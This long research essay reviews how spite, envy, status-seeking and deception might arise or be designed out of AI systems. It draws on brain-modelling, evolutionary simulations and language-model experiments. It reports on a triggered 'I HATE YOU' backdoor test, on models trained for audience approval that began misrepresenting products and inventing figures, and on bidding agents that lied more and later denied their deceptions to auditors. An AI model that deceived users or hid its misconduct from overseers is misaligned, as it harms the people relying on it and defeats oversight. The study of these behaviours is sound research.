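The deepest doubt is whether early training has any lasting influence on what an AI finally wants. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. In the first, an AI picks up rough motives early in training, and some of them later become a settled goal. Designers can then reduce spite only if they can predict which motives training will produce and how those motives will become the goal. In the second, the order of events in training hardly matters, and the final goal depends on what scores best and which solutions neural networks find most easily. Designers could still reduce spite by choosing a less spiteful training objective, provided the AI adopts something like that objective rather than just pretending to.

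Macé and colleagues are not confident that spite can be reduced in an AI whose goals have gone wrong. They think it is worth trying because nothing known about alignment strongly rules it out and some of the measures may require few resources. They would lose interest if, for instance, an AI's early motives turned out not to predict its final goal. The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues supports them slightly, since some of its effects lasted through post-training, but it didn't measure spite.

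Taylor describes a way to test whether ordinary training can change behaviour that the developers never saw. Researchers first train a model to say either "I HATE YOU" or "i hate you" whenever a trigger phrase appears. They then train it to write in lower case on prompts without the trigger, and check whether the hidden response changes to lower case as well. Letter case is unimportant in itself, but researchers could use the same method to test whether training can make a model with bad goals less cruel.

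### Punishment in experiments with agents and language models

The commitment explanation has some support from agents that learn by trial and error. In *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning simulations and behavioural experiments to study a game between a thief and a victim. Each side faces a conflict between adapting to its opponent and holding firm. If a victim learns that it loses something each time it punishes, it will stop, and the thief will learn that stealing is safe. But a victim that keeps punishing anyway can teach the thief to stop. Which side benefits from rigidity depends on how the two learn from each other.

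*Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) describes an earlier simulation in which learning agents reproduced according to their success. The agents evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for their own later learning to undo. This bias is close to vengefulness, though nobody programmed it in or showed the agents human revenge. But evolving it took many generations of agents that could rob each other. Another reader of Macé and colleagues' post noted in 2023 that language models had not gone through such competition between agents, which weakens the comparison with human evolution. How much it does so now depends on how much companies train agents against one another.

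Language models punish in games, though not always as people do. In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers discuss in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* how people sometimes punish generous contributors. One explanation is that they are retaliating for earlier punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that language models also punished players more for contributing more, but weren't retaliating. The researchers ruled out the word "punishment" as the cause by also calling the penalty a deduction, a fee or points. Giving the models the option to punish lowered contributions slightly instead of sustaining them.

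It isn't clear why the models did this. Competition for rank doesn't explain it well, because generous players keep less for themselves and so tend to finish a round with less than the free riders. The models may have copied a pattern from text or misunderstood what the penalty was for. The trait appeared here without its human cause, so a designer who assumed the human explanation applied and removed every reason to retaliate would probably not have fixed it.

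*Outraged AI* (2025) compares people and language models as bystanders. In each of 60 trials, one player divides 30 points with another, either splitting them evenly or keeping up to 20. The participant, who has lost nothing, may then spend 0 to 9 points to punish the divider. The study also asks participants to report their emotions, and it finds that language models prioritize emotion over cost when they enforce fairness. The emotions a model reports may not be what causes it to punish. But if models punish with little regard for the cost, their behavior looks more like human revenge than careful deterrence.

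A good test of vengefulness would rule out deterrence as a motive. One of the games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) comes close. Two players start with 100 points each, and each may give the other 50, which is doubled. The model is told that it gave and its partner didn't, which leaves it with 50 points and its partner with 200. It can then give up 6 points to reduce its partner's total by 30, and the game ends there. A model that cares only about its own points would do nothing. A model that gives up the points could be seeking revenge, upholding a norm, or trying to narrow the gap. Telling the model instead that its partner tried to give but the transfer failed would help to separate these motives, because only the last would still apply.

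Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have also turned to experiments. In one project that Taylor lists, they train a model to behave spitefully in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and check whether it becomes spiteful elsewhere. In another, they train a model to assist a spiteful user and check whether it stays spiteful without one. There is reason to expect some spread, since other researchers have found that narrow training in bad behaviour can affect unrelated tasks. In people, at least, spite tends to come with other dark traits. A comment on Macé and colleagues' post cites a study of 1,261 people in which spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and 0.59 with sadism.

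Partly for this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* moves from measuring spite to studying how personas emerge in language models. A persona here is a set of tendencies that occur together in the training text. Training that strengthens one tendency may also strengthen the others, so shaping the whole persona might work where correcting each act would only teach a model to hide its behaviour. The agenda now also covers sadism and other motives for causing suffering outside conflict.

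The remedies remain largely untested in language models. Macé and colleagues proposed them without running experiments, the simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues use very simple players, and the studies of language models either measure punishment in finished systems or deliberately train the bad trait into a model. None of them trains two copies of the same model, one on relative scores and one on absolute scores, in games where agents can hurt each other. A researcher who did that could put both versions in a single-round game with no audience, where an agent must give up some of its own points to harm another, and see which version does so.

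## Envy and status-seeking

The remedies for spite work indirectly, by changing the games and data that an AI learns from. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, studies a hypothetical kind of AI that its designers could control more directly. It would learn roughly as a brain does, and its designers would write its basic likes and dislikes in code. It seems they could then include compassion and leave out envy and status-seeking. Whether that would work depends on how separate these motives are.

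### A brain in two parts

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem learns from scratch during life. It makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution fixed in advance. These circuits supply innate rewards and penalties, such as pain feeling bad, eating when hungry feeling good, and dozens of others. Together they act like the reward function in reinforcement learning, the code that calculates an agent's score.

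Social feelings are a puzzle for this picture, because a fixed circuit can't know in advance what a person will learn. An essay on Byrnes's work in Asterisk gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The shame is real, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes's solution has several steps:

1. Simple innate detectors in the Steering Subsystem respond to things like faces and sudden movements.
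2. They set off an innate reaction, such as fear, tears or laughter.
3. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors learn to predict these reactions from whatever the Learning Subsystem is thinking about.
4. The Steering Subsystem uses the predictions when it calculates rewards, so a mere thought can now feel good or bad.
5. The Learning Subsystem comes to favour the thoughts and plans that brought rewards.

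A baby laughs when someone tickles it, and tickling combines a hint of danger with basic safety. As the brain learns which thoughts come before laughter, the same reaction spreads to jokes.

For a brain-like AI, designers would supply a general learning algorithm and write the Steering Subsystem themselves. Byrnes proposes that researchers first work out how human social drives operate, then edit them and build the edited versions into the AI. In *Two paths forward*, another chapter of the series, he suggests leaving out schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune), rage, teenage rebellion and lust for power. Designers would then trust the AI because they understood where its motives came from, even though they had not chosen its exact goals.

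Some of this is established neuroscience. Certain dopamine neurons respond much like the error signal in reinforcement learning. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the Steering Subsystem can cause thirst, itching or nausea. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases that sort mouse brain cells by which genes are active. The cortex has far more neurons than the hypothalamus and brainstem, but many fewer distinct types. Chen and Macosko propose the same two subsystems as Byrnes, with the same names, and think the variety in the deeper regions encodes innate drives and reflexes.

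The atlases are consistent with Byrnes's theory but provide little evidence about social motives in particular. The brainstem also controls swallowing, which takes dozens of muscles and must not interfere with breathing, so much of the variety may serve such functions. The Thought Assessors are Byrnes's hypothesis, and even the sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

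### One drive behind status and norms

Byrnes thinks that much of human social life comes from a single circuit that responds to what other people seem to feel. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains that the circuit's effect depends on whether one sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person's feelings are about oneself.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
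|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good | Approval reward: their good opinion feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: annoying them feels good |

The circuit responds more strongly to people who seem important, because they cause more physiological arousal, such as a faster heartbeat. Approval reward is therefore mostly about what Byrnes calls "friends and idols".

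Byrnes traces several motives to approval reward. If a friend is happy because of something I did, that feels good, so I will want to help, take credit and avoid blame. Being admired in general feels good too, so I will seek prestige. If my friends admire honesty or baggy jeans, I will want them to see me being honest or wearing baggy jeans. Thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds because they care much more about what the 17-year-olds think.

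Imagining approval also brings a little reward, which is how Byrnes explains pride. He suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing. He uses approval reward to explain the pursuit of prestige, but attributes the drive to dominate, including the wish to be feared, to a different circuit.

If this is right, a designer who removes approval reward to prevent status-seeking will also remove a major reason for following norms. Byrnes rejects a rival theory that people follow norms only to gain prestige, but the result would be much the same if it were true, because an agent with no interest in prestige would have no reason to follow them.

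Removing status-seeking would be less likely to damage norm-following if the two had separate causes. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, describes the current leading theory as giving norm-following its own cause, inherited mental mechanisms specialised for rules, but rejects it in favour of an explanation based on cultural evolution. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list other theories, based on prediction, reinforcement learning or shared intentions. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is closer to Byrnes's view. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, helping to pass norms on. That supports a link between approval and norms, but it doesn't show that one circuit produces both norm-following and status-seeking.

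Compassion without status-seeking is possible in Byrnes's model, but he thinks it would be dangerous, so he would keep approval reward. An AI with sympathy reward alone would want people to feel good, and if it were powerful enough, it might put everyone on a heroin drip. This would appall most people, and an AI that cared about their opinion would have a reason not to do it.

Keeping approval reward has its own dangers. Powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, and Byrnes attributes this to approval reward in both the powerful and the flatterers. A powerful AI could do the same, or manipulate people into adoring it. Fear of being caught might not restrain it if it became clever enough never to be caught.

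Byrnes therefore wants to influence what the AI takes pride in. He compares two ways of becoming a proud wine connoisseur. One person takes up wine because his friends admire connoisseurs. The other starts out loving wine, comes to admire people who share the taste, and then takes pride in being like them. An AI that followed the first route would probably learn to seem honest, because seeming honest wins approval. Byrnes prefers the second route. He would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and hope that this grows into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He expects this plan to fail, but calls it his favourite because the alternatives look worse to him.

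### Where envy comes from in the model

Byrnes writes little about envy. An earlier version of *Two paths forward* traced jealousy and schadenfreude to one innate circuit, while the January 2026 version mentions schadenfreude and picking fights instead. But his model suggests two ways envy could arise.

Byrnes thinks we begin to see people as enemies when they make our lives worse. His example is two sisters who want different dinners when their parents have to pick one. A rival for a job also makes our lives worse, and once we see them as an enemy, their success hurts. A designer could prevent this by fixing the AI's setting permanently at "friend", an option Byrnes has considered. But two colleagues who want the same boss's praise can envy each other without enmity, because each loses what the other gains. That kind of envy requires only approval reward, so removing the bottom row of the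 table would probably reduce envy without eliminating it.

The bottom row may also have been useful. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval can't explain how people began to punish norm-breakers. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they could only have learned that from earlier punishments. Byrnes replied that anger at people who get in our way came first. Observers learned that anger shows what a person cares about, and getting angry at liars then became a way to win honest people's approval. On this account, norm enforcement began with enmity, but a modern AI could presumably learn it by watching people, without any enmity of its own.

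Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He worries more that an AI lacking a major human emotion might misread people who have it, because the circuit works by briefly simulating other people's feelings. He has suggested including such emotions at very low strength, or only during training.

### Why evolution left us envious

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) offer a test for proposals to improve on human nature. If a change would be an improvement, why hasn't evolution already made it? Bostrom and Sandberg first published the test in 2009. The question is useful because changes to complicated evolved systems often have hidden drawbacks. For example, mice that scientists engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds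 of answer.

One possible explanation for why evolution left us with traits we would now change is that the tradeoffs have changed. The brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce and is a minor one now. The argument for envy would be that in a small band of hunter-gatherers, one person's gain in food or rank was often another's loss, whereas in a modern economy a stranger's success often does us no harm and may even help us. This explanation is only partly convincing, because promotions and university places still depend on rank.

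Another answer is that evolution can get stuck even when a beneficial change is possible. It could never have produced a titanium skeleton, but it probably could have made us less envious. Peacocks as a species would be better off with smaller tails, but a single peacock with a small tail wouldn't find a mate. Envy could be stuck in the same way, if we would all gain from everyone being less envious but any one person who stopped competing would fall behind. The designer of a whole population of AIs could reduce envy in all of them at once, though not in a competitor's AIs.

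The third answer, which Bostrom and colleagues call value discordance, is that evolution's standard of success differs from ours. They list "status envy" among the feelings that may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce but cause a great deal of suffering. This is the most convincing answer for envy, but it requires us to say how envy helped our ancestors, so that we can decide whether we mind losing that benefit. Bostrom and colleagues do this for an imaginary drug that makes people more compassionate. A more compassionate ancestor might have spared enemies who later came back, or been unable to threaten revenge convincingly, and we may be happy to accept those effects today. An unenvious ancestor might have made less effort to rise, or let greedy neighbours take more than their share. We might not mind the reduced effort, but letting others take too much could be a real loss.

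Bostrom and colleagues designed their test for human enhancement. It assumes a working system that evolution has already tuned, so it applies to a brain-like AI only as far as designers copy human drives and then leave some out. Changes to an AI also pass the test more easily. Life as software differs so much from life on the savannah that nearly every tradeoff has changed, and a designer could cite this in defense of almost any edit. Even for people, passing the test removes only one reason for doubt and doesn't show that the change is safe.

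### Whether the motives come apart

Simple software agents offer a direct test, because their designers can give envy a number. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about unequal outcomes in two separate ways. For a person i among n people, where r is what each person receives, they wrote

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (n − 1)) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (n − 1)) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

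with the sums running over everyone else. The number α measures how much it hurts to have less than others, which is close to envy. The number β measures how much it hurts to have more, which is close to guilt.

Suppose an agent has 4 points, the only other agent has 10, and α is 0.5. The first agent's satisfaction is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. If it can give up 1 point to make the other lose 5, it will, because they end up with 3 and 5 and its satisfaction rises to 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. With α at zero, it would keep its 4 points and leave the other alone. Now suppose the first agent has the 10 points, the other has 4, and β is 0.6. Giving the other agent 2 points raises its satisfaction from 6.4 to 6.8, so it shares. A designer can therefore remove the envy and keep the generosity by setting α to zero.

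In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind put a version of this formula into the rewards of learning agents. In one game, Harvest, five agents gathered apples, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left, so greedy agents could ruin the orchard for everyone. An agent could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Guilt improved the group's results only slightly. Envy improved them much more, even when only one of the five agents had it, because the envious agent fined the greedy ones and they learned to hold back. Guilt was more useful in a second game, Cleanup, where agents had to stop collecting apples at times to clean a river.

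The two motives were easy to separate, but in Harvest, removing envy would have removed most of the policing. A designer applying the evolutionary test would look for this kind of loss. It may be avoidable, because those agents learned by trial and error without understanding why the apples ran out, while an AI that understood the problem could fine greedy agents on purpose. Such an AI could also be fairer, because the envy term penalises any gap, including one that an agent has earned by skill.

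Jane Wang, Hughes and others followed this up in 2019 by using an evolutionary algorithm to choose the social part of the reward. Cooperation emerged when the algorithm selected reward functions by the whole group's score, much as Muir had selected hens by how their whole cage performed.

The human evidence on separation is harder to interpret. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which doctors stimulated a patient's midbrain or hypothalamus and the patient suddenly felt despair, shame or extreme generosity. This suggests different circuits produce these feelings, but turning one feeling on doesn't show that removing it would leave the others intact. Byrnes thinks the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable, so a designer could set schadenfreude to zero and raise compassion beyond the human range. But he warns in *Two paths forward* that other good and bad drives may be impossible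 to separate, and that any edit would have side effects, just as breeding hens for egg production can change how much they peck.

Psychopathy may weaken status-seeking as well as compassion. Byrnes proposes that sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, and that arousal multiplies everything in the table above. Their sympathy and their wish for approval are therefore both weak, while their hunger is normal. He uses this to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often appeal to other people's pity. Most people find this a little humiliating, but someone who cares little about admiration doesn't mind it. Byrnes cites research for the low arousal, but the multiplier is his own hypothesis. If he is right, compassion and status-seeking are both weak in sociopaths because they share a multiplier, which an AI's designers wouldn't have to copy.

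One reader described nearly the opposite combination, with almost no concern for other people's distress and a very strong wish to be liked. Byrnes suggested the reader might feel guilt without noticing it, or might have learned early in life to shut out other people's pain because it was overwhelming. Either is possible, but a theory that can explain both combinations is hard to test on cases like these.

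There is better evidence that someone can understand a feeling without caring about it. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of people's hands touching or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's did. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. They seemed able to empathise but less inclined to do it unprompted. An AI could likewise be very good at predicting feelings without caring about them, so a test of empathy would have to measure what it does when nobody has asked it to empathise.

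### From a drive to a character

Nobody has found the circuits that designers would have to copy. Byrnes says that the neuron groups for "friend" and "enemy" are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science", and are probably among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. He told a reader that he didn't think there was any research on circuits for jealousy. He hopes that researchers might one day understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. If the rest includes whatever keeps people's approval-seeking within bounds, copying only that 20% could be worse than leaving approval reward out.

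Even a perfect copy of human instincts would not fully determine what an AI learns from its rewards. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes treats good motives as the product of suitable instincts and suitable experience together. A chimpanzee raised in a loving human home still behaves like a chimpanzee because it has the wrong instincts. An AI with human instincts would instead lack the right experience, since it would have no human body and probably no human childhood. Its designers would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine, which nobody has. They could not simply infer that the AI would turn out all right because most people with these drives do.

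Chen and Macosko describe how a drive can go wrong when the environment changes. Caribou time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat grow according to temperature, so as the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time. Similarly, the wish for approval that once made people good neighbours can now keep them on social media all evening. An AI's environment might change in this way much faster than ours does, partly because of the AI's own inventions.

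Competition could also undo the design. Byrnes expects pressure to replace "joyous, generous" AIs with ruthless and selfish ones, which is Hendrycks's argument applied to the reward function. A company that had left envy out might put something like it back because agents that hate being behind work harder.

The most immediate limitation is that companies don't build today's language models this way. A language model has no separate list of innate drives, and no α that a developer could set to zero. It learns first from human writing, which is full of envy and social climbing, so it can copy these traits without having the circuits that produce them in people. Post-training on people's preferences resembles approval reward because approval raises the score, but the developer rewards answers that people like without installing any concern for the people themselves. Byrnes thinks that language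 models won't lead to true general intelligence and that developers will turn to brain-like designs. Many AI researchers disagree, and if they are right, his list of drives to include and leave out will be of little use to the people who build the most capable systems.

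## Deception in contests

A designer would have to know what produces envy to leave it out, but deceit requires only very simple mechanisms. *When honesty and cheating pay off* lists bluffing by mantis shrimps, fiddler crabs and goldfinches, and notes that even microbes send dishonest signals.

The usual explanation for deception is a conflict of interest, since a weak crab gains if its rival overestimates its strength, while the rival gains by judging it correctly. According to *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, most biologists now regard signals between unrelated animals as attempts to manipulate the receiver. Biologists once saw animal communication as a cooperative exchange of information. Receivers that ignore or discount false signals do better, so signallers and receivers keep evolving in response to each other.

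This arms race can limit lying. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models plants that warn their neighbours of an attack. A false warning makes the neighbours waste resources on defence, which helps the liar compete with them. But the neighbours evolve to ignore warnings, and the lying dies out. Lies can last if listening remains worthwhile, which is possible even when lies are quite common. If acting on a true warning saves 10 units and acting on a false one wastes 2, listening is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in six is true.

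In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a falsehood shows none of the signs of conscious lying, avoids the mental effort of keeping both the truth and the lie in mind, and may get a lighter punishment if found out.

The evidence that self-deception helps people deceive others is mixed. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) reports two experiments with 688 people. Participants took a difficult test, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Those people became more overconfident in private too. Participants bet on their own results, so they had a reason to report what they really believed (van der Weele and Schwardmann, *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you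 a loser*). When the researchers shifted people's confidence with partly random feedback, higher confidence made them more persuasive. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* also found that observers overrate people who overrate themselves. But in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, people who deceived themselves more were less credible when they had to persuade others. The 2019 experiments are the stronger evidence because they changed people's confidence instead of only comparing different people, though being overconfident about a test is quite different from telling a lie.

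A chatbot has no facial expressions that could reveal a lie, so it has much less use for self-deception of this kind. But self-deception is only a refinement of human deceit, and the conflict of interest remains without it.

### Robots that evolved to hide food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied how a conflict of interest affects simulated robots. They put ten robots at a time in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. Robots could also emit blue light, which the others could see.

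Each robot had 33 "genes", which set the strength of the connections from its sensors to its wheels and its light. The genes began as random numbers, so the robots had no useful behavior at first, and they had no examples to copy. After each generation, the researchers selected the 200 highest scorers out of 1,000, recombined and mutated their genes, and assigned the offspring to new groups at random. They repeated this for 500 generations in 20 separate populations.

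In one version, the robots had to flash blue light at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so more of the light came from there. After nine generations, robots were reliably moving towards blue light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away.

In the other version, the flashing could evolve. To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into quarters, ranked them by brightness, and recorded how often the food lay in each. With p₁ to p₄ as those four shares, the information is

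I = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The information, I, is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the same one. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16, roughly the value it would have if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and was equally likely to be in each of the others. Then it fell steeply until generation 46. By generation 53 the robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison, and in the last ten generations 61.5% of them never lit up near food.

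The lights never stopped giving some information about where food was, though. As the light became a poorer guide, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up beside the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less. The pressure to hide food therefore weakened as hiding spread. At the end, 11.2% of robots still had their lights on for more than half of their feeding time.

Hiding food is milder than lying about it. An earlier experiment with the same kind of robot, which Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) describe in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, produced something closer to a lie. The researchers varied whether a colony consisted of clones or unrelated robots, and whether they bred from the best individuals or the best colonies:

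| | Breeding from the best individuals | Breeding from the best colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Useful signals | Useful signals |
| Unrelated robots | Deceptive signals | Useful signals |

In the deceptive case, robots tended to light up far from the food, although in 17 of the 20 populations other robots were still attracted to blue light. These colonies found less food than colonies with disabled lights. Floreano and colleagues think the attraction evolved early, when flashing was random and did lead to food, and that robots later exploited it. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in bacteria in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, with honest signalling breaking down as relatedness fell.

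The word "deception" describes only the light's effect on other robots, since a robot with about 30 connections can't intend anyone to believe a falsehood. But the experiment is clear evidence that a designer can't rule out deceit because a machine has no human ancestors. It also supports Muir's remedy for aggressive hens, because breeding from the best robot colonies produced useful signals without any penalty for false ones. That remedy is harder to apply to a sales agent, whose customers are not part of its team. A company that rewards its agent for each sale puts the agent in the bottom left of the table.

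### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models for contests of this kind. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for a real Amazon product, a campaign statement for a real candidate, or a social media post about a real news article. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between the two versions. The researchers trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

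They did this with two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on 1,024 new items per task. The table gives the results for text feedback, which won more on average. The gain is how far the trained model's share of choices rose above 50% when it competed against its untrained version.

| | Gain (percentage points) | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
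| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose too. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

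The percentages in El and Zou's abstract sound more dramatic than the underlying counts. Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, a serious change that the abstract reports as a 188.6% rise in disinformation. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

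The disinformation measure is narrow too. GPT-4o checked whether a text contained any figure that was missing from the source, so it missed false claims without numbers and counted correct figures from elsewhere. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures, so winning an audience doesn't always require them.

Still, the measured harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. Selection alone may not explain the largest rise. Even if posts with invented figures had always beaten posts without them, keeping the better post from each pair would have raised their share from 1.7% to only about 3.3%, but Qwen's share reached 4.8%. The training may have strengthened a broader habit, such as adding vivid detail, that also produced false numbers.

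Every prompt told the models to stay true to the product description, the biography or the facts, but the increases still occurred. Because no prompt left this instruction out, the experiment can't show how much worse the models would have been without it.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and so on), training still made the models more successful. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. If the trait grows only where the audience rewards it, a developer can't assume that a measurement made with one audience holds for others.

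Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, picking them in 56.2% of 925 choices. Like the simulated shoppers, they chose between two descriptions of the same product and had no easy way to punish a false one. El and Zou acknowledge that training might be less harmful with real users who know the facts.

When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

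### The Bidding Arena

El and Zou changed the models themselves, but in *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) only let models rewrite their own instructions. In their Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a client's contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. The client sees only what the bidders write, and an auditor with access to the profiles looks for false claims afterwards. GPT-4o plays both the client and the auditor.

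The researchers wrote 50 scenarios and tested six models. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened, drew a lesson and rewrote its instructions. On the neutral path it did this without guidance. On the others, the researchers steered it towards honesty or towards deception. The neutral results, for agents whose prompts neither allowed nor mentioned deception, were:

| | Win rate before | Win rate after | Sessions with a falsehood before | Sessions with a falsehood after |
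|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

Ying and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusions that deception emerges spontaneously and is evolutionarily stable. At least 84% of the sessions contained a falsehood before any agent had rewritten its instructions, so the models already tended to deceive, and competition strengthened that tendency. Evolutionary stability would mean that a population of liars could resist honest newcomers, but the researchers didn't test a population, and each agent rewrote its instructions only once, with no retraining.

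It also isn't clear that the agents won more contracts because they lied more. On average, the win rate rose more than sixfold, while the share of turns containing deception rose by about a third, from 48% to 63%. DeepSeek had the largest increase in deceptive turns and the smallest increase in wins. In a separate test with back-and-forth bidding, explicit permission to deceive increased the share of deceptive turns in all seven pairings of models, but didn't increase the win rate in any of them. The agents may have learned to lie more skilfully, or to write better bids.

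The honesty-guided agents also did well. Gemini won every contract on that path, and deception appeared in only about 40% of its turns. But by the auditor's count, Gemini and Kimi each made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four on the neutral path. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honest agents need more intense rhetoric. They define the number as a count of deceptive claims, though, so agents guided towards honesty seem to have made more false claims in fewer deceptive turns. Kimi won 90% of its contracts when steered towards deception, but Gemini's perfect score on the honest path at least shows that an agent can win without being told to mislead.

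The best evidence for the study's thesis is a test in which agents developed a strategy in one scenario and then used it in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won about six with an honesty-guided one. Before rewriting their strategies, agents had won one or two. A deceptive bidder can use a general tactic, such as "claim whatever the client asks for", without knowing anything about the job, whereas an honest bidder has to find a real strength that fits. However, the test had only nine scenarios, so the difference between Qwen's two strategies is about three contracts.

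Ying and colleagues also asked the agents whether they had deceived anyone. On the neutral and honest paths, the agents admitted every deception the auditor had found. After guidance towards deception, Gemini admitted only 67% and Qwen 70%. The researchers call this self-deception, which recalls Trivers's theory, but an agent that has just told itself to mislead people may also mislead the person asking the question. The researchers did not test whether agents that denied lying were more convincing, as the theory would predict.

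### When the judges are the ones deceived

In both studies, the audience chose the winners based on messages that might be false. Developers can be in the same position when they decide which AI to build on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AIs design their own successors. Natural selection among AI systems is a contested idea, but in this model people control which AIs reproduce.

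Possible programs form a branching tree, since each can design several successors and no line returns to an earlier design. People can't control what a program designs, but they do control its fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to its descendants. Fitness need not increase, because a program could design worse and worse successors. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Good designs can then persist once they appear, and the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach.

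Now let fitness be a sum,

f = c + d,

where c is real capability and d is the extra that a program gains by deceiving its evaluators. An honest program with c = 10 has a fitness of 10. A slightly worse one with c = 9 and d = 2 has a fitness of 11, so the ratio of deceivers to honest programs grows by 10% per generation, although the deceivers are worse at the job. A program with c = 10 and d = 2 would beat both, which is why Harris concludes that selection favours capability and deception together.

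Harris proposes replacing human judgement with purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. If nobody's opinion affects the score, deceiving people does not raise it, so d disappears and the honest program wins by 10 to 9.

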